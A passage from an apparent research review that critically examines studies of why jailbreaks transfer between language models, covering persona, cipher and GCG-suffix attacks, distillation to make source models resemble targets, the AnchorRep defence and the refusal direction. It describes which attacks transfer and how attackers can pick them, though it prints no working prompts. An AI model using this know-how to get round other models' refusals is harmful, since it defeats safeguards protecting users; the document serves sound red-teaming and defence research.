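| Second attack | 0.6 | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| Third attack | 0.3 | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Fourth attack | 0.1 | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Success rate | | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| AUROC | | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

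Targets A and B both have a perfect AUROC, although three times as many attacks succeed on B. Just as many attacks succeed on C as on B, but the source predicts well which ones will succeed only in the case of B. A high AUROC therefore helps an attacker choose which attacks to try first, but it doesn't measure how many will work.

Attacks on a poorly defended target often succeed whatever the source model, so a high success rate is little evidence that the two models are similar. AUROC largely removes this effect because it compares attacks with one another on the same target.

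It does not remove differences between the attacks themselves. Some strategies work on most models and others on hardly any, and models answer some of the 313 requests more readily than others. Two models will therefore have an AUROC well above 0.5 even if all they have in common is that generally effective attacks work on both and generally ineffective ones fail on both. This would raise the scores of dissimilar pairs as well as similar ones. Calculating the AUROC separately for each strategy would reduce the problem.

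Random variation between answers also affects the score. Angell and colleagues found that, for nearly one in five prompts, the same model gave at least one answer with the lowest possible score and one with the highest. If a target gives a harmful answer to a certain attack 5% of the time, the attack has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of producing at least one harmful answer in ten and being counted as a success. In the talk, Angell described ten answers as "nowhere near enough" to catch rare harmful responses. This noise would usually pull the AUROC towards 0.5, so it is more likely to hide a relationship with similarity than to create one.

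### A loose correlation

Angell and colleagues averaged the AUROC in both directions for each pair of models and plotted it against the pair's similarity. Angell said that the two "loosely" correlate. No highly similar pair had low transfer, but some dissimilar pairs transferred well. A developer could therefore take high similarity to a public model as a warning that attacks on that model are likely to be informative about the developer's own model, but could not take low similarity as reassurance.

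Even the warning is based on only a few highly similar pairs. If there had been 20 such pairs, all independent and with no exceptions, the true exception rate could still be as high as 14%.

The correlation was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell connected with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis's claim that larger models converge. However, only six of the 20 models are that large: three versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, two Qwen models and one Gemma model. They form 15 pairs, three of which compare two versions of the large Llama. With so few models, the tighter correlation could easily be due to which models were available rather than their size.

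Averaging the two directions also hides any difference between them. A pair with an AUROC of 0.9 in one direction and 0.6 in the other gets the same score, 0.75, as a pair with 0.75 in both. Averaging is natural because neighbour overlap has no direction, but an attacker always works from one particular model to another, and the plot cannot show how well similarity predicts transfer in that direction.

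### The choice of layer and the number of independent pairs

Angell and colleagues chose the layer that best predicted transfer, which may exaggerate the correlation. The effect may be small, because Angell recalled that the layer was probably the only setting they varied, and neighbouring layers tend to give similar scores. A stricter test would choose the layer using some of the models and measure the correlation on the rest.

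A larger problem is that the 190 pairs formed by the 20 models are not independent, because each model appears in 19 of them. If one model has unusual hidden states and also responds unusually to jailbreaks, all 19 of its pairs will probably have low similarity and low transfer. That model alone could then produce a visible trend.

The effect on statistical significance can be large. With 190 independent pairs, two unrelated quantities would have a chance correlation of about 0.07 in size. With 20 independent observations, it would be about 0.23. The right figure for the 190 pairs formed from 20 models probably lies between the two.

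A permutation test accounts for the overlap. The researcher shuffles the names of the 20 models in the table of similarities, leaves the table of transfer scores alone, and recalculates the correlation. Each shuffled table still has 19 pairs per model, so thousands of shuffles show how large a correlation would arise by chance with the same overlap between pairs.

### Family as a confound

Of the 190 pairs, 57 contain two models from the same family and 133 contain models from different families. Angell pointed out in the talk that models from different families were less similar. Models in one family may also have the same gaps in their refusals, so family could account for the whole correlation.

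If every same-family pair had a similarity of 0.5 and an AUROC of 0.85, and every other pair had a similarity of 0.3 and an AUROC of 0.75, the overall correlation would be perfect. But similarity would predict AUROC no better than knowing whether the two models belong to the same family. To find out whether similarity adds anything, researchers have to measure the correlation separately for same-family and cross-family pairs.

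Even a correlation within each group could come from a shared cause, since some models in a family share more training data than others. Wertheizer and colleagues cite work by Li and others which found that overlapping training data increases both similarity and transfer. Angell said that similarity in his own results might also be a proxy for the real cause, and gave this as his reason for then changing similarity experimentally.

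### Persona attacks and ciphers

In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell and colleagues also compared types of jailbreak. Persona attacks use ordinary language to give the model a role or a plausible reason to comply. Cipher attacks disguise the request by altering its text, for example by removing the vowels. The researchers report that persona attacks transfer "far more often" than cipher attacks. They suggest that attacks in natural language exploit representations that models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of individual models.

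The pattern fits the similarity hypothesis, but it would also appear if persona attacks were more successful in general. Suppose that persona attacks succeed 40% of the time on each of two unrelated models, and ciphers succeed 5% of the time. Then 40% of the persona attacks that work on the first model would also work on the second, compared with 5% of the ciphers. Persona attacks would transfer eight times as often without any shared representations. In the talk, Angell described persona attacks as probably the most successful type.

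Ciphers can also fail because the target model does not understand them. Angell showed an example in which a model misread a request written without vowels and gave harmless advice on a related subject. Such an attack can transfer only if the second model can decode the text, and the study's models range from half a billion to 70 billion parameters. Poor transfer may therefore reflect differences in ability more than differences in geometry.

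AIM, a persona attack in which the user asks the model to play an amoral character, does not fit the proposed explanation well. Angell said that it worked extremely well on three to six of the 20 models, including Qwen2.5 7B and the Gemma 2 models, but was not very strong on the others. An attack in plain English can therefore depend on weaknesses that most models lack. Qwen and Gemma are separate model families, so models can share such a weakness without belonging to the same family.

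The comparison of attack types was qualitative. A more informative test would measure, separately for persona attacks and ciphers, whether attacks transfer better between similar models. If the explanation is right, similarity should predict transfer much better for persona attacks than for ciphers. Angell thought that different types of attack might work through different mechanisms, in which case no single measure of similarity would predict transfer for all of them.

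### Opposite results within and between families

Wertheizer and colleagues did separate the two kinds of pair. Before testing their AnchorRep defence, they compared 20 existing models and related several measures of similarity to the success rate of transferred attacks. All the attacks were text suffixes found with GCG, the search method that Zou and colleagues introduced.

The table shows rank correlations, which are positive if more similar pairs tend to have higher success rates and negative if they tend to have lower ones.

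| Similarity measure | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| CKA on harmful prompts, middle layer | +0.910 | −0.336 |
| Variance explained | +0.722 | −0.509 |
| RSA on harmful prompts | +0.739 | −0.685 |
| Distance ratio | +0.571 | −0.298 |

Within families, the results appear to strongly support the similarity hypothesis, but between families, attacks transferred less well to more similar models on all four measures. Taken at face value, this would mean an attacker targeting a model from another family should start from the least similar source available.

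Wertheizer and colleagues nevertheless rely on the same-family results to conclude that the correlations point to shared geometry as the mechanism behind transfer. But their defence is meant for attacks from an architecturally different model, where the correlation has the opposite sign to the one their explanation requires. These correlations therefore do not explain why the defence should work, although it may.

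The negative results are uncertain. The four measures use the same models and attacks, so their results are not independent. The correlations cover 13 models according to the table's caption, but 12 according to the main text. With 13 independent observations, a chance correlation would be about 0.29 in size, roughly as large as those for CKA and distance ratio. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the RSA result.

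Differences in how well models resist attacks could explain a negative correlation. On a separate set of transferred attacks, the undefended Mistral model had a success rate of 11.8%, compared with 5.3% across all five tested models. If the most vulnerable models have unusual representations, pairs that include them will have low similarity and high success rates. Pairs with similar representations may consist of two well-defended models, so few attacks transfer between them. Similarity would then appear to prevent transfer, although the target's defences would be the cause.

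The same problem affects the correlation of +0.910, because it covers three families at once. Suppose the 13 models divide into families of five, four and four, which gives 10, 6 and 6 same-family pairs. Suppose also that one family is low on both similarity and success rate, another is in the middle on both, and the third is high on both, with no overlap between their ranges. The overall rank correlation would then average about 0.87, even if similarity predicted nothing within any family. The real families may not be so cleanly separated, but only separate figures for each one could rule out this effect.

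### Which models count as a family

The result also depends on which models the researchers include and how they group them. Wertheizer and colleagues use three families, Mistral, Llama and Eastern, which they describe as architecturally coherent, and exclude models they call outliers. Going from 20 models to 13 removes 112 of the 190 pairs. "Eastern" appears to refer to where the developers are based, which is a looser connection than a shared design or training history.

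Excluding outliers is safe only if the reason for excluding them is unrelated to the result. A model with low similarity to the rest of its family would look like an outlier. If attacks transferred well to it anyway, it would be evidence against the hypothesis, and excluding it would strengthen the same-family correlation.

Using similarity to decide which family a model belongs to can reverse the sign of a correlation. For example, five pairs of models from different families, listed from least to most similar, might have attack success rates of 30%, 25%, 20%, 50% and 60%. The rank correlation between similarity and success rate is then +0.6. If researchers reclassified the two most similar pairs as same-family because they are so alike, the three remaining pairs would have a correlation of −1. The two reclassified pairs have high similarity and high success rates, so they would be likely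 to strengthen the positive correlation among same-family pairs. This would produce the same pattern as in the table, with no change to any model or attack.

The split between the correlations of +0.910 and −0.336 is therefore only as reliable as the rules for grouping the models into families. Researchers could avoid this problem by defining the families in advance from public records of each model's developer, architecture and starting weights, and by also reporting the correlation for all 20 models.

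### Comparing the two studies

The negative correlation between families does not directly contradict the positive trend that Angell and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things.

| | Angell and colleagues | Wertheizer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts for measuring similarity | Harmless | Harmful, for CKA and RSA |
| Main similarity measure | Neighbour overlap | CKA |
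| Depth in the model | About four fifths | Half |
| Attacks | 33 existing strategies | GCG suffixes |
| Measure of transfer | AUROC | Success rate |

The last difference may matter most. A success rate rises when the target is generally weak, whereas AUROC mostly depends on whether the same attacks work on both models. Attacks can rank similarly by strength on two models from different families even if hardly any succeed on the second. Calculating both outcomes for the same pairs would show whether this explains the disagreement.

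The choice of attacks could matter too. Angell and colleagues mostly used strategies not tailored to the source model. A GCG search, by contrast, adjusts the suffix until it works on the source model, so the result may depend on details that other models lack. Nobody has tested the two explanations directly against each other.

Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, found no general correlation between how similar two image networks are and how well attacks transfer between them. This is evidence against assuming that similarity always predicts transfer, but it does not settle the question for jailbreaks, because image classifiers have no refusals to bypass.

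### Closed and newer models

The two language model studies do not establish whether similarity predicts transfer to current closed models. Angell and colleagues studied only open-weight models, the newest from 2024, and the five models that Wertheizer and colleagues defended are no newer. Angell and colleagues also note that their models are all text-only and share one general design. They leave mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, to future work.

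Angell said in the talk that GCG suffixes no longer work well on most models. Correlations based only on GCG are therefore a weak guide to the attacks people now use.

The main obstacle to studying closed models is that neighbour overlap and CKA both require hidden states, which outsiders cannot see. Large red-teaming competitions, in which many people try to break deployed models, can show which attacks work on which models. Their organizers could test whether attacks transfer more often between models with the same developer, similar release dates or similar outputs, but without hidden states they could not test whether similar internal geometry predicts transfer. A company could run the full test on its own models, and two companies could compare theirs by exchanging only lists of nearest neighbours for an agreed set of prompts.

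## Experiments that change similarity on purpose

Two groups have gone beyond correlations between existing models by training models to change how similar they are. Attacks transferred better when Angell and colleagues made source models more like their targets, and less well when Wertheizer and colleagues made target models less like another model. Both results fit the idea that similarity causes transfer, but the training in both experiments also changed the models' answers and refusals.

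### Imitating another model's harmless answers

Angell and colleagues used distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's answers. They then developed attacks on the student and tested them on the teacher. They used only the teacher's answers to harmless instructions, so the training data included none of its responses to harmful requests. They also trained the student on its own refusals of harmful requests, because further training can weaken a model's safety training.

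They did this with three pairs of models from different families. Similarity here is the intersection over union of the two models' nearest neighbours.

| Teacher (target) | Student (source) | Rise in similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.14 (from 0.28 to 0.42) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.10 to 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.10 to 0.12 |

In the largest case, the share of neighbours that the two models had in common rose from about 44% to 59%. Some of this rise may be specific to the prompts, because the researchers trained the student on the teacher's answers to instructions from Alpaca, a public collection, and measured similarity with instructions from the same collection. Measuring similarity with other instructions would show how far the rise extends.

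To measure transfer, they took the attacks whose strength on the student exceeded a threshold and averaged their success on the teacher. After distillation, this average rose for all three pairs at every threshold they tried, with larger increases at higher thresholds. They also searched for new attacks against each student before and after distillation, and those found afterwards always transferred better.

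*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* says in the introduction to its 2025 version that the added similarity "causally improves" transfer. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version says that distillation "systematically increases transfer". The second wording is safer because the experiment does not show that similarity produced the effect. The effect was consistent, but it comes from only three pairs and one training setup.

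### A control within one family

Angell and colleagues also distilled an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model into a 3-billion-parameter one, but the similarity between the two hardly changed. They suggest that models in one family are already about as similar as the smaller model's capacity allows, since developers often train the smaller versions on the same data or on a larger model's outputs.

This pair is close to the comparison a causal claim needs, because the student was distilled without becoming more similar to its teacher. If transfer stayed the same, the case that similarity explains transfer would be stronger, but if it rose, something else about distillation must have raised it. The paper gives no transfer results for this pair.

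In the three main pairs, similarity jumped early in training and then levelled off, while transfer kept rising. The researchers suggest that the curves differ because they measured similarity at one layer, whereas transfer depends on the whole model. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if transfer depended on how well the student imitated the teacher's answers, and the imitation kept improving after similarity levelled off.

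### Which attacks count as strong

After distillation, the researchers used the changed student to choose the strong attacks again, which also complicates the main measure of transfer. The invented example below shows how choosing them again can raise the average when the threshold is 0.5.

| | Strength on the student before | Strength on the student after | Success on the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
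| First attack | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Second attack | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Third attack | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Fourth attack | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Before distillation, all four attacks count as strong, and their average success on the teacher is 0.4. Afterwards, only the first two count as strong, so the average rises to 0.7 even though no attack works better on the teacher than before.

In the real experiment with existing attacks, too, neither the attacks nor the teacher changed, so the average could rise only because a different set of attacks passed the threshold. Success on the student may have become a better predictor of the teacher's particular weaknesses. Or the student may have become harder to jailbreak, so that only attacks that work on most models still counted as strong. The second explanation is plausible because the student's training included refusals. Reporting how many attacks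 passed each threshold before and after training would help distinguish the two.

Angell and colleagues conclude that the student inherits the teacher's weaknesses. In the example, however, the student gains no new weakness and loses two. To show inheritance, they would need to test whether attacks that worked on the teacher but not on the original student also work on the distilled student.

The newly found attacks avoid part of this problem, because they differ before and after distillation. But the search for them used text written by the distilled model. If that text resembled the teacher's phrasing, it could have helped the attacks transfer regardless of the models' hidden states. The researchers also used the "best" saved copy of each student. If they chose it by how well attacks transferred, the comparison favours the distilled models.

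### Why a third model matters

The missing control is a third model that had no part in the distillation. Suppose the average success of strong attacks on the teacher rises from 40% to 55%. If it also rises on an unrelated model, from 30% to 45%, the student has become better at picking out generally effective attacks, and its similarity to the teacher explains none of the gain. If success on the unrelated model stays at 30%, the gain is specific to the teacher.

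The researchers would also have to measure the student's similarity to the third model before and after training. Learning from Gemma might also make a Qwen model more similar to Llama, and then better transfer to Llama would not count against the hypothesis.

The 2025 version reports transfer only to the teacher, and the ICLR abstract mentions no other target. For the existing attacks, the control would need no new answers from other models, because Angell and colleagues had already run every attack on 20 models. For each pair of teacher and student, they could calculate the same average for the other 18 models.

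Even a gain specific to the teacher could arise because the student gives similar answers, not because it has similar geometry. Angell and colleagues cite Lukyanov and others, who trained a substitute model to copy a classifier and proved that this yields transferable attacks after a finite number of queries. Copying a model's behaviour can therefore be enough for transfer, and the student's new internal similarity to the teacher might be a by-product.

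### Pushing representations apart

AnchorRep, the defence by Wertheizer and colleagues, changes the target model instead of the source. The researchers add a small set of trainable weights to the model they want to protect and train them on 30 harmful requests and a larger amount of harmless text, but no jailbreaks. Training lowers the CKA between this model's hidden states and those of a second, fixed model, called the anchor, halfway through the layers. The researchers call this repulsion.

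Repulsion alone could damage the model, so the training objective has four other terms:

- one pulls the hidden states of harmful requests towards a refusal direction;
- another keeps hidden states close to their original values, above all for harmless prompts;
- a third keeps the model's output probabilities the same on harmless prompts, including ones that merely look harmful;
- the last, used for four of the five models, trains the model directly on written refusals.

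The first and last of these encourage refusal. If fewer attacks succeed after training, the cause could be stronger refusal, lower similarity or both.

The researchers tested the defence on about 2,000 GCG suffixes built against 20 source models. The table gives success rates after they checked the automatic verdicts by hand.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 36.02% | 1.14% |
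| Vicuna 7B | 2.87% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.49% | 0.43% |
| Phi-3 14B | 1.34% | 0% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 1.14% | 0.95% |

The attack success rate fell to about 1.1% or less on all five models, but it was already below 3% on four of them. About 86% of the attacks that the defence stopped were on Mistral. On Qwen, the defence reduced the number of successful attacks by only about four. On a second benchmark, with 500 attacks per model, the success rate fell from 11.8% to 2.0% on Mistral but rose from 5.4% to 6.4% on Qwen.

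The result for Llama 3 depends on the manual check. The automatic judge counted slightly more attacks as successful after the defence (2.85%) than before it (2.48%). The researchers then overturned verdicts on answers that seemed to comply but contained nothing usable, such as a description of an imaginary mind-reading machine. Excluding such answers is reasonable, but with differences this small, the result would be more convincing if the reviewers did not know which model had written each answer.

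### Removing the repulsion

Wertheizer and colleagues varied the weights one at a time on Mistral, with a Qwen model as the anchor, to find out what each term does. The table shows the results of changing only the weight on repulsion. Wrongful refusals are refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful. The original Mistral model refused 22.1% of such prompts.

| Weight on repulsion | CKA with the anchor on harmful prompts | Success of transferred attacks | Change in wrongful refusals (points) |
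|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0% | +32.4 |
| 0.18 | 0.54 | 0% | +76.4 |
| 0.35 | 0.45 | 0% | +50.9 |
| 0.7 (chosen) | 0.28 | 1.5% | +4.4 |
| 1.4 | 0.20 | 0.5% | +49.0 |

Without repulsion, no transferred attack succeeded on Mistral, even though the model was about twice as similar to the anchor as the chosen version was. Repulsion was therefore not needed to stop transfer on Mistral, the only model with much transfer to begin with. However, the model without repulsion also refused more than half of the harmless prompts, so its general tendency to refuse may explain why the attacks failed.

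Repulsion seems to have helped keep the model useful, but only at one weight. The two smaller weights produced more wrongful refusals than no repulsion did, and the largest weight also badly damaged the model's conversation. The researchers had tuned all the terms to work together, so a test that removes one compares a tuned combination with an untuned one. A fairer test would drop repulsion and retune the other weights.

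They call repulsion the core security mechanism and report that repulsion alone brings attack success close to zero but garbles the answers. They give no figures for a run with repulsion alone, and the run they cite as an example of garbled answers is the one with repulsion removed.

### Refusal and similarity across the Mistral runs

The full set of 21 Mistral runs, including the chosen one, allows a rough comparison of refusal and similarity as explanations for low transfer. In the four runs where wrongful refusals rose by less than 15 points, between 1.5% and 6.0% of transferred attacks succeeded. In the other 17, wrongful refusals rose by at least 30 points, and in 15 of those at most 0.5% of attacks succeeded. The remaining two are both listed at 2.5%, but their figures are identical in every column, which suggests a copying error. Across these runs, low transfer mostly accompanied a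 general tendency to refuse.

Similarity may still have had some effect. Two of the runs had almost the same rise in wrongful refusals, 4.4 and 4.7 points. In the first, CKA on harmful prompts was 0.28 and 1.5% of attacks succeeded. In the second, CKA was 0.67 and 6.0% succeeded. More attacks succeeded where similarity was higher, as the similarity hypothesis predicts. But the second run left out the training on written refusals, and its model garbled 17.7% of its answers to harmless prompts. The counts of successful attacks are also small. The success rates come in steps of half a point, so the test probably used about 200 attacks, which would mean 3 successes in the first run and 12 in the second.

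A test on Llama 3 also points to refusal as an explanation. When the researchers applied repulsion one layer earlier than usual, 13% of attacks from other models succeeded, compared with about 1% on the undefended model. Wrongful refusals fell from 66% to about 30%, so the training had apparently made the model more willing to answer in general.

### Does the defence work through differences between models?

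Several other results suggest that a mismatch between models is not the main reason why AnchorRep works. In one test, Wertheizer and colleagues used an undefended copy of Vicuna as Vicuna's anchor. The success of attacks from other models fell by 8 points, more than with any of the three other anchors they tried. This shows that the defence needs no second model, but it does not rule out the similarity hypothesis, because a model that moves away from its original geometry may also move away from every model that resembled it. To test the hypothesis, the researchers could compare how far similarity and attack success fell for each of the 20 source models.

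The results of attacks built directly against the defended models are harder to explain by the proposed mechanism. A GCG search succeeded for 76% of requests against the original Mistral and 40% against the defended version. Success fell in 21 of the 25 combinations of model and attack method. These attacks are never transferred from one model to another, so a difference in geometry between source and target cannot explain the fall, and the defended models must themselves have become more resistant.

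Older defences also reduced transfer without using a second model. On Mistral, three of them (Circuit Breakers, RepBend and CRL) cut the success rate of transferred attacks to 1.0–1.9%. All three had larger side effects than AnchorRep, including garbled answers to 10–34% of harmless prompts.

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that the repulsion term did much in some of the models. Plain CKA between two sets of just two vectors is always exactly 1. Centring turns each pair into a vector and its opposite, so both models' tables have the form

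K = a × (1, −1; −1, 1)

where a is a positive number and the semicolon separates the rows. Any two such tables are proportional, whatever the models are. In an appendix, Wertheizer and colleagues write that a training step typically includes one or two harmful prompts, and that the CKA calculation requires at least two. For every model except Mistral, only harmful prompts counted towards repulsion. In a step with exactly two, the term would be constant and could not move the hidden states.

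Larger numbers appear elsewhere in the paper, so repulsion may have worked in some steps. But the fall in similarity on harmful prompts could also come from the terms that encourage refusal, since pulling all harmful requests towards one direction changes how they are arranged.

### An experiment that separates geometry from behaviour

A decisive experiment would change a source model's geometry while keeping its outputs and its tendency to refuse the same. The outputs would still have to differ on some texts, because the proof by Gupta and colleagues implies that if they matched on every possible text, changing the geometry would not affect text attacks.

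Geometry can affect text jailbreaks only by affecting how a model responds to unusual inputs. Two models might answer ordinary prompts the same way and refuse the same plain harmful requests, yet respond differently to a jailbreak. The experiment should therefore hold outputs constant on ordinary prompts and plain harmful requests, but let responses to jailbreaks vary.

Davari and colleagues changed the CKA between an image network's layers with almost no loss of accuracy, which gives some reason to think that similarity between language models can also be changed on purpose. Because a few outliers can dominate CKA, an experimenter should train with debiased CKA but check the result with nearest-neighbour overlap, on prompts not used in training.

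The experimenter would start with one source model and one target from another family, and train four copies of the source for equally long.

| Copy | Similarity to the target | Outputs on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Closer | Raised | Kept the same |
| Farther | Lowered | Kept the same |
| Scrambled | Kept the same | Kept the same |
| Imitator | Kept the same | Moved towards the target's |

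A penalty on changes in output probabilities, much like one of AnchorRep's terms, would keep the first three copies' behaviour steady. The scrambled copy would learn from the target's hidden states after they had been shuffled among prompts of similar length and topic, so it would get similar training without learning how the target arranges individual prompts. The imitator would learn the target's harmless answers, as in distillation, with a penalty on any change in similarity.

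Before testing any jailbreaks, the experimenter would check that the first three copies still refuse the same share of harmful requests, wrongly refuse the same share of harmless ones, and do equally well on general tasks. They would set the allowed differences in advance and exclude any copy that exceeded them. They would also measure similarity at several layers, on both harmless and harmful prompts.

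The experimenter would leave the target and several third models unchanged. For each copy, they would take the same number of attacks, say the 500 strongest from a fixed collection, so that the result would not depend on how many attacks passed a threshold. They would then subtract the average gain on the third models from the gain on the target. If success rose from 40% to 55% on the target and from 30% to 42% on the third models, the gain specific to the target would be 15 − 12 = 3 percentage points. A second test would use new attacks, found with equal search effort and equally successful on each copy.

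The possible explanations predict different results, compared with the scrambled copy.

| What drives transfer | Closer copy | Farther copy | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared geometry | Specific gain | Specific loss | No specific change |
| Similar behaviour on ordinary prompts | No specific change | No specific change | Specific gain |
| The source's general resistance to attacks | No specific change | No specific change | No specific change |

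If the closer copy showed no gain, the training might have changed only directions that don't affect later layers. The experimenter could check this by changing the hidden states along those directions and seeing whether the responses to jailbreaks change. They would also need to repeat the experiment with several pairs of models and several training runs for each pair. Testing ten thousand attacks on one trained copy would measure that copy precisely, but it would show the effect of only one training run.

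## Other explanations of transfer

A jailbreak can work on two models for reasons that have little to do with how their hidden states are arranged, and each leads to a different prediction. The target may be easy to jailbreak, or the attack may work on almost any model. The two models may also refuse requests by a similar mechanism, have learned from the same data, or respond alike to most text.

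| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Weak target | Attacks from any source succeed on this target, even from sources unlike it |
| Strong attack | The attack succeeds on most models, whether or not they resemble the source |
| Similar refusal mechanism | An attack that weakens refusal in one model weakens it in the other, even if the models represent most topics differently |
| Shared training data | Transfer rises with overlap in data, and similarity adds nothing among pairs with equal overlap |
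| Similar input-output behaviour | Transfer follows agreement in outputs, even where hidden states differ |

### Weak targets and strong attacks

One way to separate these influences is to write the log-odds that attack a succeeds on model m as

log-odds = s_a − r_m + e_am

where s_a is the attack's general strength, r_m is the model's general resistance, and e_am is whatever is peculiar to that attack on that model. An attack of strength 2 has log-odds of 1 against a model with resistance 1, which is a 73% chance of success. Against a model with resistance 3, its chance is 27%.

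Two models can share many successful attacks even if every e_am is zero. Similarity between particular models helps explain transfer only if their values of e_am are similar, so that an attack that does unexpectedly well on one also does unexpectedly well on the other. Raw success rates combine all three terms.

General strength could itself partly reflect shared geometry, however. If all models arranged inputs in the same way, an attack that exploited the arrangement would succeed on all of them, and this success would appear in the equation as general strength. Comparing pairs of models can show whether differences in similarity matter, but it can't detect the effect of something that every model shares.

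Transfer clearly depends a great deal on the attack and the request. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) used GCG to build 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four models: Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B. They then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations per model.

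Most of the study therefore concerns transfer between requests within a single model, where the source and target have identical geometry and behaviour. Success still varied widely. Many suffixes worked on some requests, and some suffixes failed on the request they were built for but worked on others. In one set of regressions, differences among individual requests and among individual suffixes accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation on the log-odds scale. The gap in success between persona and cipher attacks may likewise reflect differences in the attacks' general strength.

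### The refusal direction

Ball and colleagues then looked for internal changes that go with success. They used the refusal direction, which earlier work by Arditi and others had introduced. It is the average hidden state of harmful requests minus the average hidden state of harmless ones:

v = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Adding v to a model's hidden states makes it refuse harmless requests, and subtracting v makes it refuse fewer harmful ones. If a is the hidden state at the end of a request and a′ is the hidden state after a suffix is added, three quantities describe the request and the suffix:

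- **Refusal connectivity** is a · v, or how strongly the plain request activates the refusal direction.
- **Suffix push** is a · v − a′ · v, or how far the suffix moves the hidden state away from refusal.
- **Orthogonal shift** is the length of the part of the change that lies at right angles to v.

Suppose v is (1, 0) and a suffix moves a request from (5, 1) to (2, 5). The connectivity is 5, the push is 3 and the orthogonal shift is 4.

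The table shows the change in the log-odds of success when each quantity rises by one standard deviation, first on its own and then in a regression with all three.

| Quantity | Qwen2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity, alone | 0.31 (n.s.) | −1.54 | 0.08 (n.s.) | 0.07 (n.s.) |
| Connectivity, with the others | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (n.s.) |
| Suffix push, alone | 2.59 | 2.87 | 3.56 | 1.28 |
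| Suffix push, with the others | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift, alone | 1.44 | 0.08 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift, with the others | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

(n.s. = not statistically significant)

Suffix push was the most consistent predictor. In Qwen2.5, raising it by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 13, which would turn a 1% chance into 12%. Connectivity mattered on its own only in Vicuna. Once the regression included the other quantities, requests that weakly activated the refusal direction were easier to jailbreak in three of the four models.

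This pattern makes sense if success depends on how much of the refusal signal remains after the suffix is added. A request whose signal starts at 5 and falls by 3 ends at 2, as does one whose signal starts at 3 and falls by 1. If two requests' signals fall by the same amount, the one that starts lower ends lower. But if suffixes bring most requests down to a similar level, the starting level alone will predict little about success.

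When Ball and colleagues altered requests or suffixes to change these quantities, success rates generally moved as predicted, though by small amounts. This suggests that the link between the refusal direction and success is more than a coincidence. But researchers choose the refusal direction because it controls refusal, so the finding that successful suffixes suppress it is partly a restatement of what a jailbreak is. The finding also doesn't explain why a suffix found on one model suppresses refusal in another.

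The study has less evidence on transfer between models, which it analysed for only one pair, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. For suffixes transferred from Llama to Qwen, a larger push again predicted success. In the other direction, too few suffixes worked for the regression to show a significant effect.

Whether a similar refusal mechanism counts as shared geometry depends on how broadly one defines the term. The same requests could activate refusal in two models, and the same suffixes could suppress it, even if the models have low neighbour overlap on harmless prompts. The refusal explanation would then be an alternative to the claim that overall similarity drives transfer, but a narrower form of the claim that models share the particular structure that attacks exploit.

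Researchers could test the narrow version by measuring the push of the same suffixes on the same requests in two models. Each push is a single number, so comparing them requires no common coordinates, only a correction for the typical size of each model's vectors. If the pushes correlated across models, and this correlation predicted transfer better than neighbour overlap did, the narrow version would be the better explanation.

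### Similar requests

Ball and colleagues also tested whether a suffix transfers better between requests with similar meanings. They measured similarity as the cosine between requests, once using each model's own hidden states and once using a separate text-embedding model. More similar requests shared more successful suffixes, but the effect was weak. Similarity explained 0% to 4.8% of the variation in success (marginal R²), whereas the three refusal-related quantities together explained 19% to 69%.

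Anisotropy may have weakened the results for hidden states, since Ball and colleagues used raw cosines. But it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the text-embedding model did even worse, with a marginal R² of at most 0.006.

This result comes from comparing two requests inside one model, whereas the hypothesis about shared geometry is about how two models represent the same requests. A suffix might ignore the topic of a request and still depend on something that similar models have in common. The weak result for similarity between prompts is therefore no evidence against an effect of similarity between models.

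### Why transfer can run mainly one way

Suffixes built on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen2.5 than suffixes built on Qwen2.5 worked on Llama 3.2. Ball and colleagues describe this as transfer from a more aligned model to a less aligned one. A similarity score that is the same in both directions can't by itself explain this imbalance, or the one Szegedy and colleagues found between image classifiers.

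Similarity could still matter despite an imbalance. In the invented example below, each of six suffixes has exactly the same push in two models, but an attack succeeds at a push of 2 in one model and only at 5 in the other.

| Push in both models | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy model | Works | Works | Works | Works | Works | Fails |
| Hard model | Works | Works | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

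Five suffixes work on the easy model, and two of them also work on the hard one, a transfer rate of 40%. No other suffixes work on the hard model, so the transfer rate from hard to easy is 100%. The models respond to the suffixes in the same way and differ only in robustness.

For a fixed set of attacks, the transfer rate is the number that work on both models divided by the number that work on the source. Only the second number depends on the direction of transfer, so the ratio of the two transfer rates always equals the ratio of the models' own success rates, here 5 to 2. An AUROC based on the size of the push would be 1 in both directions, which is one reason to prefer it for testing similarity.

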